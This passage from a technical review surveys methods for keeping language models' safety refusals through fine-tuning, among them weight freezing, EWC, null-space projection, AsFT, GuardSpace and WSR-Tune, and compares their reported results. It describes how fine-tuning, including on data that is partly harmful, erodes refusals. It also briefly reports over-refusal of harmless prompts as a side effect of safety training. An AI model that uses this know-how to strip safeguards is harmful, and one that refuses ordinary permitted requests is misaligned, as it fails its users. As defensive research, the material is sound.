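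Transplanting weights between models is a more direct test. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) copied weights from a safety-trained model into a matching model without that training, then counted how many harmful prompts the second model refused. They tested two pairs of models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, using only prompts that the safety-trained model refused and its partner answered. Copying no weights would therefore give 0 refusals out of 30, and copying all of them would give 30.

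Most of the effect came from the MLP weights, which process each token's activation separately. On prompts from AdvBench, copying all the MLP weights transferred 27 of 30 refusals in one pair and 17 in the other. Copying all the attention weights transferred 10 in the first pair and none in the second. This fits Wei and colleagues' finding that the weights important for safety and those important for general ability overlap less in MLP layers than in attention layers.

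Zong and colleagues then copied MLP weights from the safety-trained model one four-layer block at a time, each time choosing the block that produced the most new refusals. Layers 8 to 11 came first in all six searches. The blocks' effects were not additive, and in five of the six searches, copying another block sometimes made the hybrid refuse less. In one pair, copying all the MLP weights also caused over-refusal, with the model refusing 11 of 30 harmless prompts.

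The middle layers are only one of several candidates. Zheng and colleagues protected refusals from an attack by freezing the first six layers, while Guo and colleagues found the sharpest rise in sensitivity in the last layer. In *AlignGuard-LoRA*, Das, Borah and colleagues (2025) place the changes most relevant to safety in layers 25 to 30 of a 30-layer model. These experiments used different models and measured different things, and a layer whose weights can add refusals to an untrained model need not be the layer that fine-tuning damages. Still, there is no agreed set of "safety layers" for a developer to freeze.

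### Freezing, masking and penalties

Once a developer has chosen which weights to protect, there are three ways to hold them. Freezing leaves them out of training altogether. Masking multiplies each weight's gradient by a number b_i that is either 0 or 1:

new θ_i = old θ_i − η × b_i × gradient_i

A mask that never changes has the same effect as freezing, but a developer can also recalculate the mask during training, so that a weight is free at one step and fixed at the next. A penalty is less strict because it only raises the loss when a protected weight moves, and the weight still moves if that improves performance on the new task enough.

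LoRA complicates freezing and masking because the product BA it adds can change any entry of the combined matrix. Protecting chosen entries would require controlling that product.

The best-known penalty is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, derived from Bayes' rule. Suppose a network has learned task A from data D_A and is about to learn task B from separate data D_B. The log-probability of a set of weights, given all the data, is

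log p(θ | D_A, D_B) = log p(D_B | θ) + log p(θ | D_A) + constant

The first term on the right is minus the loss on the new task. The second contains everything that matters about the old task, so a developer who knew it wouldn't need the old data. Nobody can calculate it exactly for a large network. Kirkpatrick and colleagues approximated it with a bell curve for each weight, centred on the weight's value after task A, θ*_i. The curve is narrow for weights with a high Fisher score, because the Fisher score equals the curvature of the loss near a minimum.

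The logarithm of such a bell curve is −½ F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)² plus a constant. Putting this into the equation and reversing the signs, so that the most probable weights are those with the lowest loss, gives

loss = new-task loss + (λ/2) Σ F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)²

λ sets how much weight the old task gets relative to the new one. It also compensates for F_i being an average over old examples, whereas the strength of the evidence grows with the number of examples.

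A case with two weights shows what the penalty does. Let F = (10, 0.1) and λ = 1, let both weights start at 0, and let the new-task loss be ½ Σ (θ_i − 1)², so that the new task alone would move both weights to 1. The total loss for each weight is ½(θ_i − 1)² + ½F_i θ_i². Setting its derivative to zero gives θ_i − 1 + F_i θ_i = 0, so

θ_i = 1 / (1 + F_i)

The first weight ends at 1/11, or about 0.09, and the second at 1/1.1, or about 0.91. The table compares this with three alternatives. Damage to the old task is estimated as ½ Σ F_i θ_i².

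| Method | Final weights | New-task loss (starts at 1) | Damage to old task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | (1, 1) | 0 | 5.05 |
| EWC | (0.09, 0.91) | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| Equal penalty of 5.05 on both weights | (0.17, 0.17) | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| First weight frozen | (0, 1) | 0.50 | 0.05 |

EWC does less damage than the equal penalty and lets the model learn more, although the two penalties have the same total strength. Freezing the important weight does slightly less damage than EWC, but the model also learns slightly less.

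Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw the same contrast in a real network. They trained it to recognise handwritten digits with the pixels shuffled in one fixed way, then the same digits with a second fixed shuffle, then a third. Without protection, accuracy on earlier versions fell steeply. Penalising changes to all weights equally reduced this drop but left the network too little freedom to learn the next version properly. With EWC, the network learned each new version and stayed accurate on the earlier ones.

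EWC has done less well at keeping refusals. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) treats safety training on 10,000 examples as the old task and a user's fine-tuning data as the new one. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B after LoRA fine-tuning on mathematics problems or code. The figures for harmful answers are averages over three sets of harmful requests.

| Method | Harmful answers after maths | Maths score | Harmful answers after code | Code score |
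|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 24.8% | 46.4% | 20.7% |
| EWC | 44.8% | 23.8% | 8.7% | 8.5% |
| Holding final activations steady on the new data | 2.7% | 20.4% | 4.3% | 18.9% |
| Replaying stored harmful requests with the old model's output scores | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.5% | 18.9% |

After training on mathematics, EWC left most of the damage in place. After training on code, it prevented most of the damage but also more than half of the learning. Changing the penalty strength λ would shift this balance, but the same method was too weak on mathematics and too strong on code. Holding activations or outputs steady worked better on both tasks, which supports the view that weights are the wrong thing to hold constant.

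The results for ordinary knowledge are just as mixed. Yang and colleagues used EWC as a baseline when they trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on questions it had got wrong. EWC reduced the number of forgotten answers from 264 to 209 on medical questions and from 163 to 70 on commonsense questions, but increased it from 88 to 163 on school science questions.

### Newer ways to choose what may change

Later methods choose the protected weights more carefully, though most aim to protect general ability and treat safety as one part of it. Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Target Language Adaptation of LLMs via Source-Shielded Updates*, wanted to teach English-speaking chat models Nepali, Kyrgyz, Amharic, Hausa and Igbo, but had only raw text in those languages. Training on raw text tends to ruin a chat model's ability to follow instructions.

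Source-shielded updates begin with 500 examples from the model's original instruction data. Yamaguchi and colleagues use them to calculate a Wanda score for every weight, add up the scores in each column of each weight matrix, and freeze the half of the columns with the highest totals. A column contains all the weights that act on one input feature, so freezing it keeps that feature's entire contribution to the next step. Freezing scattered single weights keeps only parts of many features' contributions, and it worked badly in their tests.

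The tests used OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and 200 million tokens of each new language. Performance on English tasks fell by an average of 3.4% and 2.8%, compared with 20.3% and 22.3% after ordinary full training, and the models learned the new languages about as well as with full training. The method also kept the best safety scores of those compared. Freezing the same number of randomly chosen columns did worse, so the benefit does not come merely from changing fewer weights.

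Collaborative parameter learning, from Yang and colleagues, masks weight updates based on the signs of gradients. For each weight, it multiplies the gradient on old material by the gradient on new material, and updates the weight only if the product is zero or positive. Suppose the old gradient is (2, −1) and the new one is (−3, −2). The products are −6 and 2, so only the second weight is updated. With a small learning rate η, an ordinary step on the new material would raise the old loss by 4η, while the masked step lowers it by 2η.

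On the medical questions, this method taught the Qwen model 193 answers, about as many as ordinary training had. It erased none there or on the other three question sets. But for these results, the researchers had every known question available when calculating the old gradient, and they measured forgetting on those same questions. A developer protecting refusals would have only a sample of harmful requests. Yang and colleagues tested knowledge, not refusals, so it is unknown how far the protection would extend beyond such a sample.

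AlignGuard-LoRA, a Fisher-based method designed specifically for safety, splits each LoRA update into a part along the most sensitive directions and a remainder, and puts a Fisher-weighted penalty on the sensitive part. Das and colleagues report up to 50% less loss of safety behaviour than with ordinary fine-tuning, with little drop in performance on the new task. However, the method's formula calculates the Fisher matrix from the loss on the new task, so the large entries mark the directions that matter for that task. Das and colleagues found that moving along these directions did weaken refusals, but a matrix calculated from refusals would identify the safety-relevant directions more directly.

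*SafeAnchor* (2026) also uses Fisher information to find sensitive directions. It estimates these directions from safety examples and keeps updates at right angles to them. Its 7-billion-parameter models kept over 93% of their original safety score after three fine-tuning tasks in a row. When the series was extended to five tasks, the score kept falling at a nearly steady rate of about 1.9 points per task, so the method slows the loss but doesn't stop it.

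### Why other weights can undo safety

Wei and colleagues tested whether freezing safety weights protects refusals. They froze the weights with the highest safety scores in Llama-2-7B-chat, going far beyond the 3% they had isolated, and fine-tuned the rest on a few harmless Alpaca examples. The table gives the share of harmful instructions that the model failed to refuse.

| Weights frozen | After 10 examples | After 50 examples | After 100 examples |
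|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 9.6% | 52% | 92% | 94% |
| 19.2% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 48.1% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67.3% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing the parameters that carry safety helped when the model was fine-tuned on 10 examples, but hardly at all with 50. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning created alternative pathways around the safety mechanisms. This is plausible, though they did not trace such pathways inside the model.

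A model can stop refusing harmful requests even when the weight that responds to harmfulness is frozen. Suppose a model refuses whenever w₁h + w₂r is above zero, where h is 1 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones, and r is 1 for every request. After safety training, w₁ = 4 and w₂ = −1, so the model refuses harmful requests, which score 3, and answers harmless ones, which score −1. If w₁ is then frozen and the model is fine-tuned on harmless requests with helpful answers, training lowers w₂ to make those answers more certain. When w₂ reaches −5, harmful requests score −1, and the model answers them too. Freezing w₁ made no difference, because h was 0 in all the fine-tuning data and w₁ would not have moved anyway.

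The method that isolates weights that matter only for safety would pick w₁ and discard w₂, because harmless requests also depend on w₂. This suits a removal experiment, since deleting w₁ ends the refusals without affecting harmless requests. But it is the wrong choice for protection, because the damage comes through the shared weight, w₂.

Freezing shared weights too would help, but training could still weaken safety by changing other weights. A frozen weight of 4 that receives an activation of 1 contributes 4 to the next step. If unfrozen weights in an earlier layer reduce that activation to 0.1, the frozen weight contributes only 0.4. When Wei and colleagues froze two-thirds of the model, more than two billion weights could still change.

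Changing those weights can still weaken refusals, despite their low scores. Guo and colleagues point out that the loss of refusals depends on how sensitive refusals are to a direction and how far fine-tuning moves the model along it. In the formula ½ Σ F_i δ_i², a weight with a Fisher score of 0.1 that moves by 10 does as much damage as a weight with a score of 10 that moves by 1. The formula is only valid near the starting weights, so large movements may do more damage than it predicts.

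Li and Kim's results are more favourable to freezing. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on Alpaca and had GPT-4 rate its answers to a set of harmful requests. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the rate of seriously harmful answers from 0.3% to 16.1%. The rate rose to only 7.2% when they froze the safety-only units and the top 6% of the units that serve both purposes. It rose to 4.5% when they froze all the units of both kinds, about 72% of the model. The lower rates were not simply due to less learning, because they trained the partly frozen models for twice as long, until the training loss was at least as low as in ordinary fine-tuning. The benefit was smaller in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where the rate rose from 3% to 23% with ordinary fine-tuning and to 18.7% with the most extensive freezing.

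These findings are compatible with Wei and colleagues' table because Li and Kim's fine-tuning was much milder. When Li and Kim also counted refusal phrases on AdvBench, their Llama-2 model failed to refuse only 5.3% of requests after ordinary fine-tuning on Alpaca, compared with 94% after Wei and colleagues' run on 100 examples. Freezing seems to delay the loss of safety when fine-tuning weakens refusals only slightly. The type of data may matter as well. Source-shielded updates also froze half of the weights and preserved safety well, but the training data was raw Igbo text, which, unlike Alpaca, doesn't reward a model for answering every request.

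Some researchers try to reduce the overlap before fine-tuning. In *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, Zhao et al. (2025) separate the neurons responsible for safety from the "foundation neurons" that support general ability, so that training on a new task disturbs safety less.

In the small model above, freezing w₁ even rules out the best solution. If w₁ rose from 4 to 8 and w₂ fell from −1 to −5, harmless requests would score −5, as the new task requires, and harmful requests would still score 3. The two weights have to change by equal and opposite amounts. Projecting updates onto the null space of harmful requests would allow only such changes, which no choice of frozen weights can do.

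## Can updates be limited to directions that leave safety behaviour unchanged?

A developer can restrict fine-tuning so that a layer's output stays exactly the same for a chosen set of harmful requests. Requests outside that set get weaker protection, and a more varied set leaves the model less freedom to learn. Some methods for language models build on this restriction, while others use the alignment difference to decide which updates to allow.

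The idea of limiting updates to certain directions comes from continual learning. Orthogonal gradient descent, which Farajtabar and colleagues introduced in 2019, stores the gradients of a network's outputs on some old examples. At each step on a new task, it subtracts the part of the new gradient that lies in the subspace spanned by the stored ones, so a small step barely changes the old outputs. But each stored gradient has one number for every weight, or billions for a language model. Gradient projection memory, from Saha, Garg and Roy (2021), needs far less space because it stores the main directions of each layer's activations instead.

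Activations are enough because of the form that gradients take. For a layer that computes Wx, the gradient on one example is δxᵀ, where x is the input and δ lists how fast the loss rises with each of the layer's outputs. A training step on a new input therefore changes the layer's output on an old input by

−η δ (new input · old input)

If the two inputs are at right angles, the dot product is zero and the old output stays the same.

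### The null-space constraint

To protect refusals, a developer runs harmful requests through the aligned model and collects the activations that enter a given layer. Stacked as columns, they form a matrix X, and the layer's outputs on them are WX. An update ΔW leaves these outputs unchanged if

(W + ΔW)X = WX, which means ΔW X = 0

X has a column for every token, so it can be very wide. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the smaller matrix C = XXᵀ, which has only as many rows and columns as an activation has entries. Both matrices put the same constraint on ΔW. If ΔW X = 0, then ΔW XXᵀ = 0. Conversely, if ΔW XXᵀ = 0, then (ΔW X)(ΔW X)ᵀ = 0. The diagonal of this product holds the squared length of each row of ΔW X, so every row must be zero.

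The eigenvectors of C are a set of directions at right angles to one another. The eigenvalue of a direction q is the sum of (q · x)² over all the protected activations x, so it is zero only if none of them has any component along q. The developer puts the eigenvectors with zero or very small eigenvalues side by side in a matrix Q and calculates

P = QQᵀ

Replacing ΔW with ΔW P projects the update onto these directions. Since PX is zero or nearly zero, the outputs on the protected activations change little or not at all.

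Take a layer with one output and a single protected activation, x = (0.6, 0.8). C has the rows (0.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64). Its eigenvectors are (0.6, 0.8), with eigenvalue 1, and (0.8, −0.6), with eigenvalue 0. P therefore has the rows (0.64, −0.48) and (−0.48, 0.36). Suppose training proposes the update (1, 0), which would shift the output on x by 0.6. The projected update is (0.64, −0.48), and its effect on x is

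0.64 × 0.6 − 0.48 × 0.8 = 0

The output for the unprotected input (1, 0) still shifts by 0.64. For (0.8, 0.6), which is more like x, it shifts by 0.22 instead of 0.8. A harmful request outside the retain set therefore gets some protection if its activations resemble the protected ones, and little if they don't.

The guarantee can hold through the whole model for the protected requests. If a developer projects the updates to every weight that training changes, the first layer's outputs for these requests stay the same, so the second layer receives the same inputs as before, and so on through the last layer. Training even a few weights without projection removes the guarantee, because later layers then receive activations that the projection doesn't cover.

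The choice of optimizer also matters, because Adam, which many developers use to train language models, rescales the step for each weight separately. Its first step moves every weight by about the same amount. If a developer projects the gradient and then passes it to Adam, (0.64, −0.48) becomes something like (1, −1), which shifts the output on x by −0.2. Projecting Adam's finished update avoids this.

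### The cost in room for learning

In a layer whose inputs have 4,096 entries, 4,096 independent activations would leave no null space, just as two old examples could leave none in a two-weight model. A few hundred prompts can contain more tokens than that. The method is still usable because activations are concentrated in relatively few directions. Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* when they ran safety data through Llama-2-7B-Chat. A developer can therefore treat directions with small eigenvalues as free to update, although doing so slightly changes the protected outputs.

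Researchers choose how small an eigenvalue must be for a direction to count as free, and this choice affects what the model learns and keeps. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) applies the projection in reverse, to protect general ability while a model learns to be safer. Lowering the eigenvalue threshold, which leaves fewer directions free, helped the model keep more of its general ability, but it learned less about safety. Raising the number of protected examples from 500 to 2,000 had the same effect.

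Projection can also make learning more disruptive for unprotected inputs. In the example above, suppose the new task requires the output on (0.8, 0.6) to rise by 1. The shortest unrestricted update is (0.8, 0.6), which has length 1 and shifts the output on (1, 0) by 0.8. With x protected, the only direction left is (0.8, −0.6), which barely overlaps with the new input, so the update must have length 3.6 and shifts the output on (1, 0) by 2.9. The more the new task's activations resemble those of harmful requests, the larger the changes training has to make elsewhere.

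### Staying close to the alignment difference

Safe LoRA and AsFT need no harmful prompts. They use the alignment difference, which is the aligned model's weights minus its base model's, to estimate how safety training changed the weights, and they try to keep fine-tuning updates along that direction. This requires both sets of weights, which developers of open models often publish. The difference also includes changes unrelated to safety, because the same training usually taught the model to follow instructions.

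After fine-tuning, Safe LoRA (Hsu and colleagues, 2024) projects the LoRA update onto the subspace given by the alignment difference, layer by layer, skipping layers whose updates already lie close to it. It has been tested on Llama-2-7B-Chat in two papers that propose rival methods. In one, *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the model on four tasks with data that were 10% harmful. Safe LoRA cut harmful answers from an average of 43.1% to 17.8% and lowered the average task score from 62.7% to 60.4%. It was least effective after fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with 36% of answers still harmful.

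AsFT comes from Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, a different team from the one behind collaborative parameter learning. They argue that projecting separate layers after training disrupts what the model has learned across layers, so AsFT acts during training, through a penalty:

loss = task loss + λ ‖ΔW − C_d ΔW‖², with C_d = d(dᵀd)⁻¹dᵀ

Here d is the alignment difference, and C_d keeps the part of the update that lies along it. The penalty grows with the rest of the update. If d is a single vector containing all the weight differences, a strict projection would leave one direction out of billions and block nearly all learning, whereas a penalty leaves some freedom. If d is a weight matrix, the formula is much looser because it allows any update whose outputs d can also produce. When d is square and has full rank, this includes every update.

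To support the method, Yang and colleagues measured how far they could move a model's weights before it became unsafe. The weights could move 13 to 67 times as far along the alignment difference as along a direction obtained by training on harmful data. That harmful direction was almost perpendicular to the alignment difference, with a cosine similarity of 0.0006 (0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical), compared with 0.0085 for random directions. They conclude that safe models sit in a "narrow safety basin" and that moving out of it perpendicular to the alignment difference is dangerous.

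The measurements don't establish that moving a model's weights perpendicular to the alignment difference is harmful in general. In a space with billions of dimensions, almost every direction, including the random ones used for comparison, is nearly perpendicular to any given direction. Yet the earlier work that these measurements build on found that models stay safe when their weights move a moderate distance in random directions. A direction obtained from harmful data is dangerous because somebody trained the model to be harmful, and being perpendicular to the alignment difference barely distinguishes it from other directions.

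The same problem affects AsFT's ablation, which changes one component of the method to see what it contributes. Penalising the part of the update perpendicular to the alignment difference d reduced harmful answers, while penalising the part along d didn't. But if d is a single direction, the perpendicular part is nearly the whole update, so AsFT may work largely by making the model change less. An equal penalty on the entire update would have been a useful control.

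If AsFT works mostly by restricting updates in general, it should sometimes impair learning of the new task as well. It didn't in Yang and colleagues' own tests, but Kim and colleagues found large losses. When they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K, AsFT gave one of the lowest attack success rates but cut accuracy from 41.2% to 19.7%. Accuracy also fell from 69.8% to 36.6% in Gemma-2-9B, although it rose by four points in Qwen2.5-7B.

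### Staying out of the directions that harmful prompts use

Null-space methods rest on a different premise from AsFT, and the two can favour opposite parts of the same update. Suppose the alignment difference in a layer with one output is (0.6, 0.8), the same as the protected activation in the earlier example. AsFT would split the update (1, 0) into (0.36, 0.48), which it allows, and (0.64, −0.48), which it penalises. The null-space projection keeps exactly the part that AsFT penalises. Such an overlap is plausible because training on harmful prompts changes a layer's weights along those prompts' activations. In a real model, the alignment directions and the protected activ・directions coincide only partly, if at all, and researchers disagree about whether safety has directions of its own.

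SaLoRA (Li et al., 2025) projects the outputs of the LoRA matrices instead of their inputs. It collects the features that the original layer produces for harmful prompts, then removes the part of the LoRA output that lies along those features. If the safety feature is (0.6, 0.8) and LoRA would add (1, 0) to the layer's output, SaLoRA adds (0.64, −0.48), which leaves the component along the safety feature unchanged. This holds for every input, including harmful prompts outside the collected set. The rest of the output can still change, even for the collected prompts, and later layers may respond to that change.

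Zhang and colleagues' method, GuardSpace, combines a null space with a new way of initializing LoRA. Before training, it multiplies each weight matrix W by C, the matrix built from the activations of harmful prompts. This magnifies the directions those prompts activate. GuardSpace then breaks the product into components ordered by size and undoes the magnification. The large components have the most influence on the model's response to harmful prompts, so they stay frozen. The 128 smallest become the starting values of the LoRA matrices A and B.

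During training, the layer computes

W′x + BAPx

where W′ is the original matrix minus the starting value of BAP, so the model initially behaves exactly as before. For a protected activation, Px is zero, so the trained part adds nothing, whatever values A and B reach. Because P is part of the layer's own calculation, Adam's rescaling can't undo the protection.

The projector provides nearly all the protection. After training on GSM8K with 10% harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers 3.6% of the time with the full method and 5.2% without the special starting values. Without the projector, the figure was 52%, close to the 56% for ordinary LoRA. On news classification, the starting values alone led to 58.8% harmful answers, compared with 17.6% for ordinary LoRA. As with freezing individual weights, freezing the safety-relevant components was not enough to keep the model safe. Starting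 A and B from components with little relevance to safety does not limit how training changes them.

GuardSpace needs harmful prompts but no human-written refusals. Zhang and colleagues used 520 harmful requests to choose the starting values, and built the projector from 520 text openings in RealToxicityPrompts, a collection used to test for toxic output. When they used 120 prompts for the projector, 24.8% of the answers on GSM8K were harmful, compared with 3.6% to 5.2% when they used 220 or more. The maths score stayed at 27–28% however many prompts were used. Projectors built from two other collections of safety-related prompts, or from a mixture of all three, worked about as well. Zhang and colleagues did not report a projector built from ordinary text, so it is unclear how much of the benefit depends on the prompts being harmful.

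### Constraining weights and activations together

Peng and colleagues, whose work appeared in April 2026, argue that a constraint on weights alone is not enough. They start from an approximation of how a layer's output drifts during fine-tuning. Leaving out a factor for the layer's nonlinearity, it is

output drift ≈ W × (change in activation) + (change in W) × activation

Holding the weights fixed removes only the second term. Holding activations fixed on sample prompts removes the first, but the weights can still change in ways that alter the model's response to new prompts. The method therefore combines the two constraints.

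The argument is sound for a single layer but proves less about a whole model. For a fixed prompt, activations can change only if weights in earlier layers have changed, so an exact projection of every update would also leave the protected activations unchanged. The second constraint is useful because real projections are approximate and often cover only some of the weights. The derivation itself concerns a single matrix in each layer, the one that produces the MLP block's output.

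The weight constraint is the null-space projection described above. For the activation constraint, Peng and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features chosen from a large set. Its training text is about 100 million tokens, of which 70% comes from harmful prompts that the model correctly refuses. During fine-tuning, each batch also includes harmful prompts, and a penalty applies whenever their safety features differ from the values in the original model:

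loss = task loss + λ × average squared change in the safety features

This method requires more preparation than GuardSpace and access to harmful prompts throughout training. In the ablation, each constraint worked fairly well alone, and combining them gave the fewest harmful answers in all four models tested.

Harmful training data or a high learning rate could still overwhelm the protection. When half of the training data for a film-review task was harmful, the protected Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers 30.8% of the time, compared with 82% after ordinary fine-tuning and 45.8% with AsFT. With clean data but a high learning rate, the figure reached 68%, not far below the 80% for ordinary fine-tuning. An exact projection on every trained weight would preserve behaviour on the protected prompts at any learning rate, so the harm must have come from prompts outside the protected set, unprojected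 weights or approximation error.

### Freezing in rotated coordinates

The method that Kim and colleagues published in October 2026, WSR-Tune, returns to freezing but first changes what there is to freeze. An ordinary weight matrix multiplies each entry of the activation by separate weights. Directions that matter for safety usually cut across many entries, so no small group of weights corresponds to them. WSR-Tune rewrites the matrix in terms of the eigenvectors of C, calculated from harmful prompts and refusals:

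W̃ = WU

The columns of U are the eigenvectors. The model computes the same function as before, but each number in W̃ now controls the response to one of these directions.

In the earlier example, the eigenvectors are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). The update (1, 0) has a coefficient of 0.6 along the first and 0.8 along the second. Freezing the coefficient for (0.6, 0.8) leaves 0.8 × (0.8, −0.6), which is (0.64, −0.48). This is the same update that the null-space projection gave, so freezing can work in the eigenvector coordinates even though no choice of frozen weights worked in the original ones.

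WSR-Tune freezes individual coefficients, so it is less strict than a null-space constraint, which freezes a whole direction for every output. It scores each coefficient by the size of its gradient on harmful prompts paired with refusals, then freezes the top 10% in each layer before training on the new task. Freezing only 1% worked equally well in Llama-2-7B-Chat, where attacks succeeded 6.8% of the time after training on GSM8K, compared with 6.9% with 10% frozen.

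Most of that benefit comes from freezing itself. Attacks succeeded against the ordinarily fine-tuned model 20.8% of the time. Freezing high-scoring weights in the original coordinates reduced this to 9.2%, and changing the coordinates as well reduced it to 6.9%, while the maths score fell from 40.4% to 39%. The change of coordinates made a bigger difference in another version of Llama-2-7B, which Kim and colleagues safety-trained themselves. Attacks on that model succeeded 18.4% of the time when 50% of the original weights were frozen, and 14.7% of the time when 10% of the rotated coefficients were frozen.

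### How the reported results compare

The table gives the results that each method's developers reported for Llama-2-7B-Chat. Task scores are accuracy or a similar measure, averaged where there are several tasks.

| Method | New training data | Harmful answers: ordinary training | Harmful answers: with method | Task score: ordinary training | Task score: with method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AsFT | Four tasks, 10% harmful examples | 35.5% | 6.9% | 63.1% | 65.6% |
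| GuardSpace | Four tasks, 10% harmful examples | 43.1% | 2.7% | 62.7% | 64.4% |
| Coupled constraints | Three tasks, harmless data | 52.5% | 10.8% | 85.0% | 85.1% |
| WSR-Tune | GSM8K, harmless data | 20.8% | 6.9% | 41.2% | 39.0% |

All four methods removed most of the damage with little loss of performance on the new task, but the rows are not comparable. The first three use a classifier to judge whether answers are harmful. The figure for WSR-Tune is the share of answers that don't begin with a refusal phrase, averaged over plain requests and three kinds of jailbreak (prompts written to get around refusals). The starting points also differ, even for the same model. After ordinary fine-tuning on GSM8K, Zhang and colleagues report a maths score of 23.8%, Kim and colleagues 41.2% and Peng and colleagues 70.8%.

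Comparisons within each paper are more informative. AsFT averaged 6.9% harmful answers, about half of Safe LoRA's 14.5%, and its average task score was 3.4 points higher. GuardSpace had 2.7% harmful answers, against 8.1% for AsFT on the same four tasks. The coupled constraints scored 10.8%, against 18.9% for AsFT. Attacks succeeded slightly more often against WSR-Tune than against AsFT, but WSR-Tune's maths score was almost double. GuardSpace, the coupled constraints and WSR-Tune all use the activations of harmful prompts, but none was included in the others' tests.

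The gains from AsFT and GuardSpace also depend heavily on the harmful examples in the training data. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned on clean GSM8K data, ordinary LoRA raised the share of harmful answers only from 4.4% to 8.8%, so there was little damage to prevent. The share was 2.8% with GuardSpace and 2.4% with AsFT. When 20% of the training examples were harmful, it was 2.4% with GuardSpace but 20.8% with AsFT. These results are therefore stronger evidence about how well the methods resist contaminated data than about how well they prevent the slow loss of refusals during harmless training.

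Four other models with 7 to 9 billion parameters gave harmful answers 7.6% of the time on average after GuardSpace training on GSM8K with 10% harmful examples, compared with 6.7% before training and 53.5% after ordinary LoRA. The coupled constraints were weaker on Mistral-7B, where 24.2% of answers were still harmful. WSR-Tune helped little wherever ordinary fine-tuning had done little harm. On Gemma-2-9B, it reduced the attack success rate only from 5.4% to 5%.

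### Protecting general ability from safety training

Researchers call the loss of general ability during safety training the alignment tax. To reduce it, a developer can identify protected directions from ordinary tasks and project them out of the safety-training updates.

In null-space constrained policy optimization (NSPO), Niu and colleagues collect activations from 1,000 examples of common-sense questions, maths and code, and project every safety update onto the null space of those activations. The updates come from reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to each harmful prompt, a classifier scores their safety, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. NSPO drops the usual penalty on KL divergence from the original model, because the penalty pulls the model back towards its old, less safe answers.

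The NSPO ablation shows that the direction of an update matters as well as its size. Without the penalty or the projection, the models became safe but lost much of their general ability. Adding only the penalty protected general ability but greatly reduced the improvement in safety. NSPO largely preserved both general ability and the safety improvement. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the share of harmful answers on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, fell from 13.8% to 0.5%, while scores on seven general tests stayed the same or rose. In Llama3-8B-Instruct, the share fell from 7.5% to 0.2%, though the model's score on an instruction-following test fell by 2.9 points. Both models still gave harmful answers to more than 16% of the prompts in SORRY-Bench, a harder set.

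Sun and colleagues protect general ability with gradients instead of activations, which is closer to orthogonal gradient descent. Their method, OGPSA, calculates one average gradient for each ability the developer wants to keep, such as helpfulness or truthfulness, from about 200 examples. It turns these gradients into perpendicular directions of length 1, the columns of a matrix U, and subtracts the overlap from each safety gradient g:

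g − U(Uᵀg)

With two abilities to protect, OGPSA blocks only two directions out of billions, which leaves almost all the room for learning but gives weaker protection. Restricting updates to a null space preserves a layer's output on each protected input, however large the update. OGPSA preserves only the average loss on each set of examples, and only for small steps, because the gradients change as the model's weights change. Sun and colleagues therefore recalculate the gradients every 5 or 30 steps, depending on the type of training. In one experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ordinary safety training reduced the score on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, from 3.3% to 1.6%. With OGPSA, the score was 3.4% when the directions were recalculated regularly, but 1.5% when they stayed fixed.

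They also tested gradient projection memory on the same model with a different kind of safety training. Ordinary training lowered the score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, from 64.3% to 57.3%, while gradient projection memory kept it at 61.9% and OGPSA at 63%. On SimpleQA, the original model scored 3.3%, compared with 1.1% after gradient projection memory and 3.6% after OGPSA.

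The average gain reported for OGPSA overstates the difference it makes. After two stages of safety training on Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, the average gain over the original model was 33% with OGPSA and 19.7% with ordinary training. This figure averages relative changes on ten tests, so a small change to a very low score counts heavily. SimpleQA accuracy was 1.9% in the original model, 0.3% after ordinary training and 3.3% with OGPSA. That difference of three percentage points adds 15.8 points to the average gain, more than the entire improvement. OGPSA made a more substantial difference on IFEval, where the original score of 67.3% fell to 57.7% with OGPSA and to 43.3% with ordinary training. However, OGPSA lost some of the safety improvement. On WildChat, a safety test built from real conversations, the score rose from 15.8% to 45.8% with OGPSA, compared with 59.4% with ordinary training.

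A developer may not need an explicit projection. Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, trained Llama3.1-8B-Instruct on 4,000 jailbreak prompts with safe responses and no general data. Training every weight reduced successful jailbreaks on one test from 18.3% to almost zero, but the MMLU score fell from 54.5% to 9.3%, and models trained this way often refused harmless requests. With LoRA, successful jailbreaks fell to 0.5% and the MMLU score only to 53.5%. The researchers attribute this to LoRA's updates being largely at right angles to the main directions of the original weights.

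LoRA did not protect every ability in Sun and colleagues' tests. After one stage of safety training with LoRA, their Llama model lost two points on MMLU but 16 on IFEval, more than it lost when they trained every weight. After two stages, its IFEval score had fallen from 67.3% to 16.8%. Mou and colleagues tested open-ended conversation, knowledge, maths and code, but not IFEval.

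## Is safety separate enough from everything else for protection to last?

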